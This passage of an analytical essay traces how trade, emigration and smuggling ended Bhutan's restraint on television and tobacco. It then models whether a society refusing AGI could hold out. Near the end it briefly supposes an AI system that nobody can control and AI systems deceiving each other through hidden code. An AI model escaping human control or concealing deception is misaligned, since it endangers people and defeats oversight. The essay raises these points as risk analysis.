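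Even without Perry, Japan might eventually have given in to peaceful pressure. British incomes were roughly three times Japanese ones by 1850, but hardly any Japanese people had seen how the British lived, and they could not legally move there or send money abroad. These controls kept the income gap from putting much pressure on the government. Interest grew quickly once people could travel. Five young men from Chōshū had already broken the law to study in Britain in 1863, three years before the shogunate lifted the travel ban. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, later became Japan's first prime minister.

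## What happened when Bhutan opened up?

Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas with fewer than 800,000 people, admitted few foreigners and little foreign technology until the 1960s. Its kings, and later its elected parliament, relaxed these limits themselves, whereas Perry's fleet had ended Japan's isolation.

Fear of attack influenced Bhutan's first step in opening up. After China took control of Tibet in the 1950s, Bhutan closed its northern border and accepted Indian help to build roads. China still claims parts of Bhutan, including the Doklam plateau, where Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other for 73 days in 2017 (Chandra 2026, *Gelephu*). But China had little to do with Bhutan's rules on television or tobacco, so those rules are a better test of peaceful pressure.

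### Gross National Happiness

In the 1970s King Jigme Singye Wangchuck began saying that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product. As government policy, this means economic growth should also support culture, the environment and good government, but it does not rule out any particular technology. The Foreign Service Journal (2003) described the government as trying to adopt the useful parts of modern life and reject those that might overwhelm the country's values.

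Bhutanese researchers later turned the idea into an index. They count people as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of 33 weighted indicators, such as sleep, schooling and income. The index is

1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators in which they fall short)

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index rose from 0.74 in 2010 to 0.78 in 2022. The 2022 score reflects that 51.9% of people were classed as "not yet happy" and that, on average, they fell short in 42.2% of the indicators. Emigration surged within months of the 2022 survey, so more people can decide to leave a country even as life there improves by the government's own measure.

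The government limited tourism mainly through price. It admitted its first paying tourists in 1974 and for decades made most tourists buy a package costing $200 or more a day. In 2022 it switched to a fee of $200 a night on top of other costs, then halved the fee a year later to attract more visitors. Indians, the largest group, pay about $15 a night.

### The expulsion of Nepali-speaking residents

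Bhutan also used force to protect its culture. Many people in the south were Nepali-speaking Hindus, whom the government called Lhotshampa. The northern Buddhist elite feared that the Lhotshampa would become a majority. The elite had seen Sikkim, a neighbouring Buddhist kingdom with a Nepali-speaking majority, become part of India in 1975.

From 1988, officials used a census to take citizenship from southerners who could not prove they had lived in Bhutan in 1958. The government then made everyone wear northern dress in public and removed Nepali from schools. After protests in 1990, the authorities drove out tens of thousands of people. Himal Southasian's *Triple Trouble* describes how this shattered Bhutan's image as a country whose ethnic groups lived in peace. About 100,000 refugees, equal to roughly a sixth of Bhutan's population, ended up in camps in Nepal. Other countries, mainly the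 United States, later resettled most of them.

The dispute over the refugees continues. On 1 June 2026 Bhutan released two political prisoners after more than 18 years, according to Bhutan News Network's *Two Bhutanese Political Prisoners Released After More Than 18 Years* (2026). The two men were reportedly taken to India without identity papers, and Nepal then refused to admit them. In September two rights groups urged Bhutan and Nepal to resume talks on the refugees, according to Bhutan News Network's *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis* (2026).

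Surveys of Bhutanese opinion since 1990 therefore leave out many of the people who had most reason to object to the country's cultural policy.

### Television and the internet

Bhutan banned satellite dishes, but some families had them anyway, and people imported video recorders and watched foreign films. By June 1999 the country had 160 video rental shops, and about 80% of their cassettes were in Hindi, according to Rapten's *Mass Media*. Dawn's *The lure of TV irks Bhutan* links the end of the ban to widespread discontent at missing the 1998 football World Cup. An official who worked on technology policy gave another reason in Tricycle's *Television Comes Shangri La*, saying that in an age of globalization "we cannot be left behind".

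The government launched a national television channel and internet service on 2 June 1999. The channel broadcast for only an hour a day, but some cable companies soon offered more than 40 channels. By late 2000 they had about 10,500 subscribers.

Rapten surveyed residents of the capital, Thimphu, soon afterwards. About 30% said advertisements had influenced them, and they had bought things like shampoo, shoes and Coca-Cola. Half said they went to bed later, and at least 35% spent less time with their neighbours. Rapten did not choose respondents at random, and had no survey from before television for comparison.

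In 2003 the Guardian reported that television had brought a wave of crime and sexual promiscuity to Bhutan. *From Mani Stones to Twitter* (Avieson, 2015) argues that an official 2003 study disproved this, because 66.5% of participants thought television's overall effect was positive. According to APFA News' *Bhutan wonders if TV really brings happiness*, 7.3% disagreed. However, the study surveyed opinions, so it cannot show whether crime rose.

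The Guardian's claim had other weaknesses. Young people were also moving to towns and struggling to find work, which could have increased crime even without television. Rapten suspected that advertising might tempt some people into crime but acknowledged that nobody had researched the link. Researchers could have compared places with and without television, as they did in East Germany, because about five years after the launch 70% of Bhutanese had no electricity, according to Reason's *Bhutan's Boob Tube*.

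Some of television's early effects faded. The share of people who said it cut into their working time fell from 64.5% in 2003 to 16.3% in 2008, according to *Radio still rules* (2009). Avieson reports that people watched less foreign television as Bhutanese channels made more programmes. Television also gave Bhutan a new way to keep its own culture alive. One popular talent show had contestants sing traditional songs that were dying out.

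### The tobacco ban

Tobacco is an old product, but Bhutan's attempt to ban it shows how a small state enforces a ban beside a large neighbour that has none. Local leaders in Bumthang, the country's religious heartland, endorsed a district ban in 1989, and the government banned sales nationwide in 2004, citing public health and Buddhist teaching. People could still use tobacco and, if they paid a 100% tax, import small amounts for themselves.

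Smugglers brought cheaper tobacco across the open border with India. In 2010 parliament responded with prison terms of three to five years for smuggling tobacco or possessing more than the permitted amount. The courts soon applied the law to Sonam Tshering, a 23-year-old monk who had brought in chewing tobacco worth a few dollars. In *Sonam Tshering Vs. Office of Attorney General* (2011), the High Court of Bhutan upheld his three-year sentence and said that the law gave it little room for leniency.

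The case caused a backlash on Facebook, and the opposition leader, Tshering Tobgay, called the law "draconian" in Time's *Do Bhutan's Anti-Smoking Laws Go Too Far?*. After 59 felony arrests, the prime minister promised to change the law, according to 360info's *The world watched as Bhutan enforced a blanket ban on tobacco*. Parliament reduced the penalties for small amounts in 2012. Harsher penalties can deter smugglers, but in a democracy they also turn people against the ban.

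Adult tobacco use did not fall much under the ban, going from 24.8% in 2014 to 23.9% in 2019 (Aneja and Gopal, *Bhutan reverses sales ban on tobacco*). The trend among students is less clear. The table compares 360info's figures for 13- to 15-year-olds with Gyeltshen, Rahman and Datta's reanalysis of all the students surveyed (2024, *Trends in prevalence and correlates of tobacco use among school-going adolescents*).

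| Year | Tobacco use, ages 13–15 | Tobacco use, all students surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | no figure | 18.5% |
| 2006 | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| 2009 | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| 2013 | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| 2019 | 22.2% | 27.3% |

Tobacco use rose steadily in the wider group but fluctuated among younger students. Most of that rise came from smokeless tobacco, which is easier to hide.

The pandemic ended the ban on tobacco sales. After Bhutan closed its border with India in 2020, black-market prices rose fourfold, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bhutan lifts tobacco ban as coronavirus enters borders via cigarette smugglers*. Smuggling became riskier but more profitable, and police arrested more than a hundred people for it between March 2020 and June 2021, according to BBS, the national broadcaster. The government feared that smugglers would bring in the virus, and parliament legalised sales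 in 2021. It might eventually have done so without the pandemic, since the upper house had already recommended legal sales in 2014, according to The Bhutanese's *Tobacco Amendment Bill passed in National Assembly over COVID concerns*.

What happened next suggests the ban had kept tobacco use down somewhat. Tobacco use was 31.4% in a 2023 health survey, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Bhutan Reviews Tobacco Act as Vaping Spikes*, though the survey may not be fully comparable with earlier ones. Cigarette imports rose from 107 million in 2023 to 204 million in 2025, according to The Bhutanese's *Vaping is bad for health*. Part of that increase was stockpiling before new taxes in 2026, which were due to raise the price of a typical packet from 300 to 420 ngultrum (about $4.60). E-cigarette imports also grew, from under 1,000 in 2022 to 448,000 in 2025, and in 2026 an upper house committee proposed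 banning e-cigarettes.

### Dependence on India

India accounts for about four-fifths of Bhutan's trade, while Bhutan accounts for well under 1% of India's. Bhutan also pegs its currency to the Indian rupee. It sells India most of its surplus hydropower in summer and buys electricity back in winter, when the rivers run low. India financed most of the large dams with grants and loans, and hydropower loans make up more than half of Bhutan's foreign debt.

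Bhutan's dependence on India is extremely asymmetric, and India may have used it to put pressure on Bhutan in 2013. That July, less than two weeks before the final round of an election, India stopped subsidising Bhutan's cooking gas and kerosene. The prime minister had been seeking closer ties with China, and many Bhutanese thought India was punishing him. India said an agreement had expired. The ruling party lost heavily, and India restored the subsidies within weeks.

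If this was leverage, India was using it to influence Bhutan's foreign policy. India does not seem to have pressed Bhutan to admit television or legalise tobacco. It affected those rules mainly because films and cigarettes were for sale just across the border.

### Emigration to Australia

When Bhutan reopened its borders in September 2022, young people began leaving in large numbers. Over the following year Australia issued more than 15,000 visas to Bhutanese citizens, equal to about 2% of Bhutan's population. For comparison, East Germany was losing about 1.4% of its population a year in the early 1950s. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some Bhutanese had postponed their plans during the pandemic and not everyone who gets a visa moves. By late 2024 about 9% of Bhutan's people had gone abroad.

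Several thousand of Bhutan's roughly 30,000 civil servants left their jobs in 2022 and 2023, and teachers were the largest group. Emigrants sent home about $100 million in 2022, a little over 3% of national income, but a mountain village that lost an experienced physics teacher could not use that money to find a replacement quickly.

Average income in Australia is about 17 times Bhutan's at market exchange rates, and four or five times after adjusting for prices. The larger ratio matters to someone who plans to save in Perth and build a house in Thimphu. Nearly 30% of young people in Bhutan's labour force were unemployed in 2022. Bhutanese schools teach mainly in English, which makes it easier for graduates to study and work in Australia. Some people come back. *Bhutanese couple trades Australian dream for roots back home in Bhutan* (Dema, 2026) describes a couple who returned in 2022 because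 they missed home.

Bhutan's past restraint probably explains little of this emigration. Nepal never had comparable limits on television or tobacco, yet it is poorer than Bhutan and receives about a quarter of its national income from workers abroad. Both countries are landlocked and mountainous, with few large employers. Bhutan did start building roads and schools late, but its economy then grew quickly for decades, largely because of hydropower.

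### Bitcoin and a new city

The government has responded to emigration by adopting new technology. Around 2019 its investment company began using hydropower to mine bitcoin, which made Bhutan less dependent on selling electricity to India. By late 2024 it held about 13,000 bitcoins, worth close to $1 billion, or about a third of a year's national output. The government had already spent about $100 million of its cryptocurrency earnings on higher pay for civil servants, partly to persuade them to stay. However, the value of the reserves depends on bitcoin's volatile price.

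In December 2023 the king announced the Gelephu Mindfulness City, a special region of about 2,600 square kilometres near the Indian border, nearly 7% of the country. It will have its own laws and courts, and an airport is due there in 2029. The government pledged up to 10,000 bitcoins to the project in December 2025, and Tobgay, now prime minister, promoted it to investors at the United Nations in September 2026. On 1 November 2026 Bhutan held a ceremony there after more than 40,000 people helped build 108 Buddhist monuments, according to EconoTimes' *Bhutan Completes 108 Stupas for Planned Gelephu Economic Hub* (2026).

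The city may also host AI. In June 2026 its authority signed a letter of intent with a small Canadian company, SATO, for a hydropowered data centre that would serve customers in India and South Asia. The centre would start at 5 megawatts and could grow to 500. But Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that SATO's existing site has only 20 megawatts and that the company is losing money.

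Gelephu would put foreign business in a separate place, as Japan did with the Dutch at Dejima, but Bhutan wants to attract foreigners rather than contain them. Bhutan News Network's *From UN Sales Pitch to Reality* (2026) describes critics' questions about the project's effects on land, public finances and human rights. Gelephu is in the region from which Bhutan expelled many Nepali speakers, so investors may build on land that refugees once farmed.

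### Which limits survived

Bhutan still charges tourists a nightly fee, forbids climbing on its highest mountains and requires national dress in schools and government offices. It also bans growing tobacco and making tobacco products. Most of these rules affect foreigners more than Bhutanese people, or affect only a few producers. National dress is an exception, since many Bhutanese wear it every day, but they can change into jeans after work. The rules that failed banned things that ordinary people could see or buy just across the border.

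Demand from Bhutan's own people did most to end the limits on television and tobacco. This demand had an effect even without elections, since the king legalised television before Bhutan became a democracy in 2008. Smuggling and illegal satellite dishes helped by making the bans harder to defend. Emigration became a major problem only after most of the limits had gone, so it cannot have caused their removal. It is now probably the strongest pressure on the government to bring in foreign companies and technology, because higher pay at home is the most direct way to compete with Australia for workers.

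## Could these pressures alone end restraint in a peaceful world with AGI?

Even if nobody could invade it, a society that refused AGI could give up its restraint much as Bhutan did, because its own people wanted what it forbade. The outcome would depend on how quickly it lost members and support, and on whether anything replaced them.

### A future that nobody chose

Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he said that people at the end of such a process will probably find their world reasonable. Someone who grows up in a society run by machines may like it, but that does not mean earlier generations chose it.

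Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an unwanted advantage, separate states could agree to ban them and keep the agreement, or defence could become so much stronger than attack that each society could ignore its rivals. If at least one of these is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

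Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, and the formula leaves out extinction and AI takeover. The formula shows how confident a person must be in at least one of the safeguards to dismiss the danger.

Modern societies make many uncompetitive choices and survive. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. First, people can afford uncompetitive choices because incomes are far above subsistence, but incomes stay there only while output keeps up with population. Second, technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate an uncompetitive practice before conditions change, but it would have more time if progress eventually slowed. This fits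 Allan Dafoe's view that uncompetitive choices are possible only for a time.

### Does safety from conquest protect a way of life?

Assadi's island hunter-gatherers were cut off from traders as well as invaders. The same would be true of groups of galaxies once the expansion of the universe separates them, in tens of billions of years. Neither case is much of a guide to a well-defended country with an open port.

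In Assadi's account, defence works if a society can ignore its competitors without giving up its say over the future. But citizens might not ignore a richer neighbour, even if their government does. If half of the societies with a strong defence still lost their restraint through trade, emigration or attraction, the last factor in the example above would rise from 50% to 75%, and the minimum chance of an evolutionary future would rise from 21% to 31.5%.

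That adjustment goes too far by counting every loss of restraint as unwanted. People who know what they are giving up and still prefer a life with AI have chosen their future. The same isn't true of families who leave a village only because they expect their neighbours to go.

Peace would remove some of the pressure, since many of the social structures that disappeared had lost wars. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could change political incentives, gives an example from historical research. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to small elites who fought from chariots. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated once mass armies could win.

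Milner and Solstad's figures give a rough idea of how much rivalry between states affects the adoption of technology. Use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26% a year on average, and by 5.6% when power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average. Their model is linear, so growth would fall to about 2.9% if power were one standard deviation more concentrated than average. Use would then double every 24 years instead of every 16. This suggests that weaker rivalry would slow adoption without stopping it, but only tentatively, because a world where one state holds most of the power is not necessarily peaceful.

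### Outcompeted without an attack

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined what competition might do to "uploads", minds copied from human brains into computers. In one scenario, they hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to do their writing, and finally to make decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and complex civilisation in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those that spend time on friendship, art and games fall behind.

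Bostrom did not predict either outcome. His paper aimed to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to lead somewhere good. But part of its argument applies to a society that forgoes technologies. A state that protects valuable but inefficient activities has to compete with states that don't, and Bostrom expected such a state to become marginal, die out or abandon its policy. It might abandon the policy early if it foresaw defeat.

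Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax the most efficient competitors and subsidise the kinds of life people value. It could be either a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and Bostrom warned that an oppressive singleton could be permanent.

Bostrom noted that a group can keep its numbers while its share of the world's people and wealth shrinks, so a society that forgoes technologies could become marginal without dying out. Suppose a society stays at 10 million people while a world population of 10 billion grows by 1% a year. Its share falls from 0.1% to 0.01% in about 230 years. Bostrom thought becoming marginal would still be a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported better lives. People who only wanted to go on living as they do might not mind.

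Their survival would depend on secure property, which Bostrom doubted would last. More powerful competitors might steal what they wanted, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a single country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and the largest economy could pull further ahead.

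The essay tentatively concludes that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output and make a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology. If it succeeded, peace would last only as long as the leader wanted it to. A society that forgoes technologies could be safe in such a world for centuries without any means of defending itself.

### How small losses add up

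Suppose a society loses a fraction *d* of its members each year, after adding births and newcomers and subtracting deaths and departures. After *t* years its size is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × (1 − *d*)^*t*

A society with a net loss of 1% of its members a year halves in 69 years, and after 500 years fewer than 1% are left. At 0.1% a year, halving takes 693 years. Any constant rate of loss eventually empties the society, so restraint can be permanent only if losses fall towards zero or births and newcomers replace them. The decline in losses can be gradual. If the annual loss rate starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, membership never falls below about 61% of its original level.

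The same arithmetic applies to repeal. If parliament has a 1% chance of dropping the ban each year, the ban has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. Unlike emigration, repeal can end restraint for everyone at once.

The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that half the members would never leave and the other half leave at 2% a year. The total loss is still 1% in the first year, but numbers now follow

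*N*(*t*) = 50 + 50 × 0.98^*t*

| Years | Everyone equally likely to leave | Half never leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 91 |
| 69 | 50 | 62 |
| 200 | 13 | 51 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 50 |

After ten years the two societies look almost the same, but one is on its way to disappearing and the other will settle at half its original size. Early emigration figures are therefore a poor guide to whether restraint will last. A better guide would be whether people who have stayed for 20 years leave at the same rate as the population did at first.

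The committed half must also pass on its commitment. If its couples have two children each and 5% of those children grow up willing to leave, the group shrinks by 5% a generation and halves in about 365 years. Bostrom made the general point that as many people must gain such values as lose them. By the growth condition that the Amish meet, couples would need just over 2.1 children each to make up for the 5% loss, which is far below the Amish birth rate but above the rate in most rich countries.

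Some people expect groups with large families, such as the Amish, to become a large share of humanity. Assadi told Hear This Idea that this was still open to debate, and recommended a research note arguing that passing high fertility from parents to children does not guarantee long-term growth. A group can have many children and still shrink if too many of them join another society.

### What AGI could strengthen

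AGI could make the income gap much wider than any gap between modern neighbours, but longer life might attract more people than higher income. Thirty more healthy years are worth having even for someone who has decided that they own enough. Assadi thinks advanced biotechnology might one day stop people dying of old age. If only the advanced partner had that biotechnology, keeping to a ban on AI would mean, for some parents, letting a child die of something that doctors across the border could cure.

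The society could import the medicine or send patients abroad, as the Amish use hospitals run by other people. That would work for a vaccine or an operation, but less well for a treatment that needed an AI system to monitor the patient every day, because the patient would have to either stay abroad or bring the system home.

If people at home also lived much longer, each would have more time to decide to leave. Someone with a 0.1% chance of leaving each year has about a 6% chance of leaving within 60 years and a 63% chance within 1,000.

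AI could also make persuasion stronger. Visits from West German relatives had more political effect than television, perhaps because they involved personal conversation. An AI system could hold such conversations with everyone in a country at once and explain how life abroad would help with each person's problems, such as a bad back or a dull job. But people might trust a foreign AI less than a relative, and a government could block the AI more easily than it could ban family visits.

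### What AGI could weaken

The pull of a richer society might fade once people had most of what they wanted. How much it fades depends on how quickly extra income stops adding to satisfaction. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. Assadi notes that it may level off faster than that. A simple formula of this kind is

satisfaction = −1 / income

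Under this formula, satisfaction approaches a ceiling. The table applies both assumptions to two societies that start with equal incomes and grow at 2% and 10% a year. It shows how much satisfaction a person would gain by moving, with the gain in year 10 set at 100.

| Year | Income gap | Gain if each doubling adds the same | Gain if satisfaction levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 100 | 100 |
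| 20 | 4.5 | 200 | 121 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 300 | 114 |
| 50 | 44 | 500 | 83 |
| 100 | 1,902 | 1,000 | 32 |

If satisfaction levels off as income rises, the gain from moving peaks after about two decades and then falls, even though the income gap keeps growing. By then people at home are well off too, so extra money would add little to their satisfaction. A society that expected this could concentrate on keeping its members through the first few decades.

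The calculation leaves out status and health. People who judge their income by their neighbours' may never feel they have enough, and money that buys extra years of life does not lose its value in the same way. The Intelligence Curse also questions whether abundance would end competition, pointing out that tensions between countries have risen recently even though the world is richer than ever.

AGI could also make self-sufficiency easy. If small machines could turn local materials into most goods, a society would need few imports, and foreign governments would lose most of their leverage over it. A society that banned such machines could still buy simpler things that AI had helped to design, such as hardier seeds or solar panels that last for a century. It could buy these once and store them, whereas an online service can disappear within hours, as the June 2026 directive showed.

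An advanced supplier could guarantee delivery of goods that a society had to keep importing, such as medicines, by putting down a deposit that it would forfeit if it cut them off. Assadi describes a similar proposal for environmental treaties, in which countries that sign would deposit large sums and lose them if they broke the rules. If the supplier had the same population as the importing society and 9.6 times its income per head, a deposit worth a tenth of the importing society's annual income would be about 1% of the supplier's own. A third party would have to hold the money where the supplier could not seize it.

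Advanced AI might help people preserve their values. Values usually change as one generation replaces another, but an AI system need not age, can keep exact copies of its instructions, and can return to an earlier version if its goals drift. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values far into the future. A society that refused AGI could not use it this way without breaking its own rule. It could ask a foreign government to run such a system at the border, but then its restraint would depend on that government. Preserving a rule exactly might also be unwise, since the Amish have kept their way of life partly by revising their rules.

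Finally, an advanced partner that needs few workers, as in Restrepo's model, might not admit migrants. That would keep people in the restraining society, but it would not make them support its ban.

Most of these protections require the society to use some AI itself or to rely on the goodwill of people who do. Longer lives and better entertainment abroad would attract its members whatever it decided about AI. A society that refused AI completely would therefore face the strongest pressures and have the fewest protections against them.

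### Would a narrower ban leave only a small gap?

A society could avoid much of this pressure by forgoing only dangerous capabilities and using the rest of AI. Its members would get most of the medicine and much of the income, so fewer would have a reason to leave.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated what a fairly broad version of this policy might cost. The report compares two possible economies between 2025 and 2045. In one, AI tools help people work but never replace them. In the other, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can be copied. Across many simulations, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

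A few extreme results raise that average. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points. At that difference, if the economy with tools grew at 2% a year, the gap would be about 1.7 to 1 after 20 years and would take 60 years to reach 4.5 to 1. People live with many larger gaps today, but this one would keep growing.

The result depends partly on how Sytsma set up the model. The size of the human population limits growth in the economy with tools, and Sytsma assumes that agents remove that limit. The model also compares two alternative futures rather than two neighbouring societies. A society that used only tools could buy machines and copy ideas from a neighbour that used agents, which would narrow the gap. In about 2% of the simulations, the economy with tools grew faster because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

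A ban could also be much narrower than Sytsma's. A society that forbade only AI systems able to design dangerous viruses would give up some medical research but little income. But many people who worry about AI think the danger comes from systems that can act, copy themselves and do research without human supervision. In Sytsma's model, these abilities produce the growth. Economies in which AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce grow at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045, while partial use of agents adds much less.

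The reply therefore works if the danger comes from particular uses of AI, but largely fails if it comes from autonomy in general. A narrow ban would also need constant revision, because the computing power required for any given ability keeps falling.

Even an expensive ban could be worth its cost. Sytsma estimates that forgoing agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 100 years of output, lowering its probability by three percentage points would be enough. A small country that gave up agents while everyone else used them would probably reduce that risk by far less.

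### One community or the whole world

Suppose 20 societies forgo a technology, and each has a 1% chance of giving in every year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are still holding out is 13% after ten years and about one in 500 million after 100 years, though at least one of them is almost certainly still holding out then.

If the aim is to preserve a way of life in which people teach their own children and do their own work, it is enough for one society to hold out. But if the technology could release a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, every society has to hold out, because the first to give in endangers the rest. For a 90% chance that all 20 hold out for a century, each could have at most about a one in 19,000 chance of giving in each year. The real odds would differ if the societies influenced one another or if, for example, a new cure tempted them all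 in the same year.

Trade, emigration and cultural attraction could therefore end restraint in enough places that it no longer prevents catastrophe, even if some societies maintain it. Preventing catastrophe would take an agreement covering every society able to build the technology, including the advanced partners. The Intelligence Curse suggests that AI may eventually help people reach such agreements, but predicts that it will replace workers first. The essays also caution against letting a single power impose the rules, because nobody could correct it if it became corrupt.

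AI systems might trust each other more easily than governments do because they could, for example, show each other their code. Assadi is doubtful, because the inner workings of today's AI systems are hard to read. Experts can miss deception even in ordinary code. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

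An agreement on safety would be easier to win support for than one that protected a way of life. Citizens of a technologically advanced partner could die in a pandemic too, so they have a reason to support a ban on technologies that could cause one. They have no such reason to give up AI so that people in another country can live without it.
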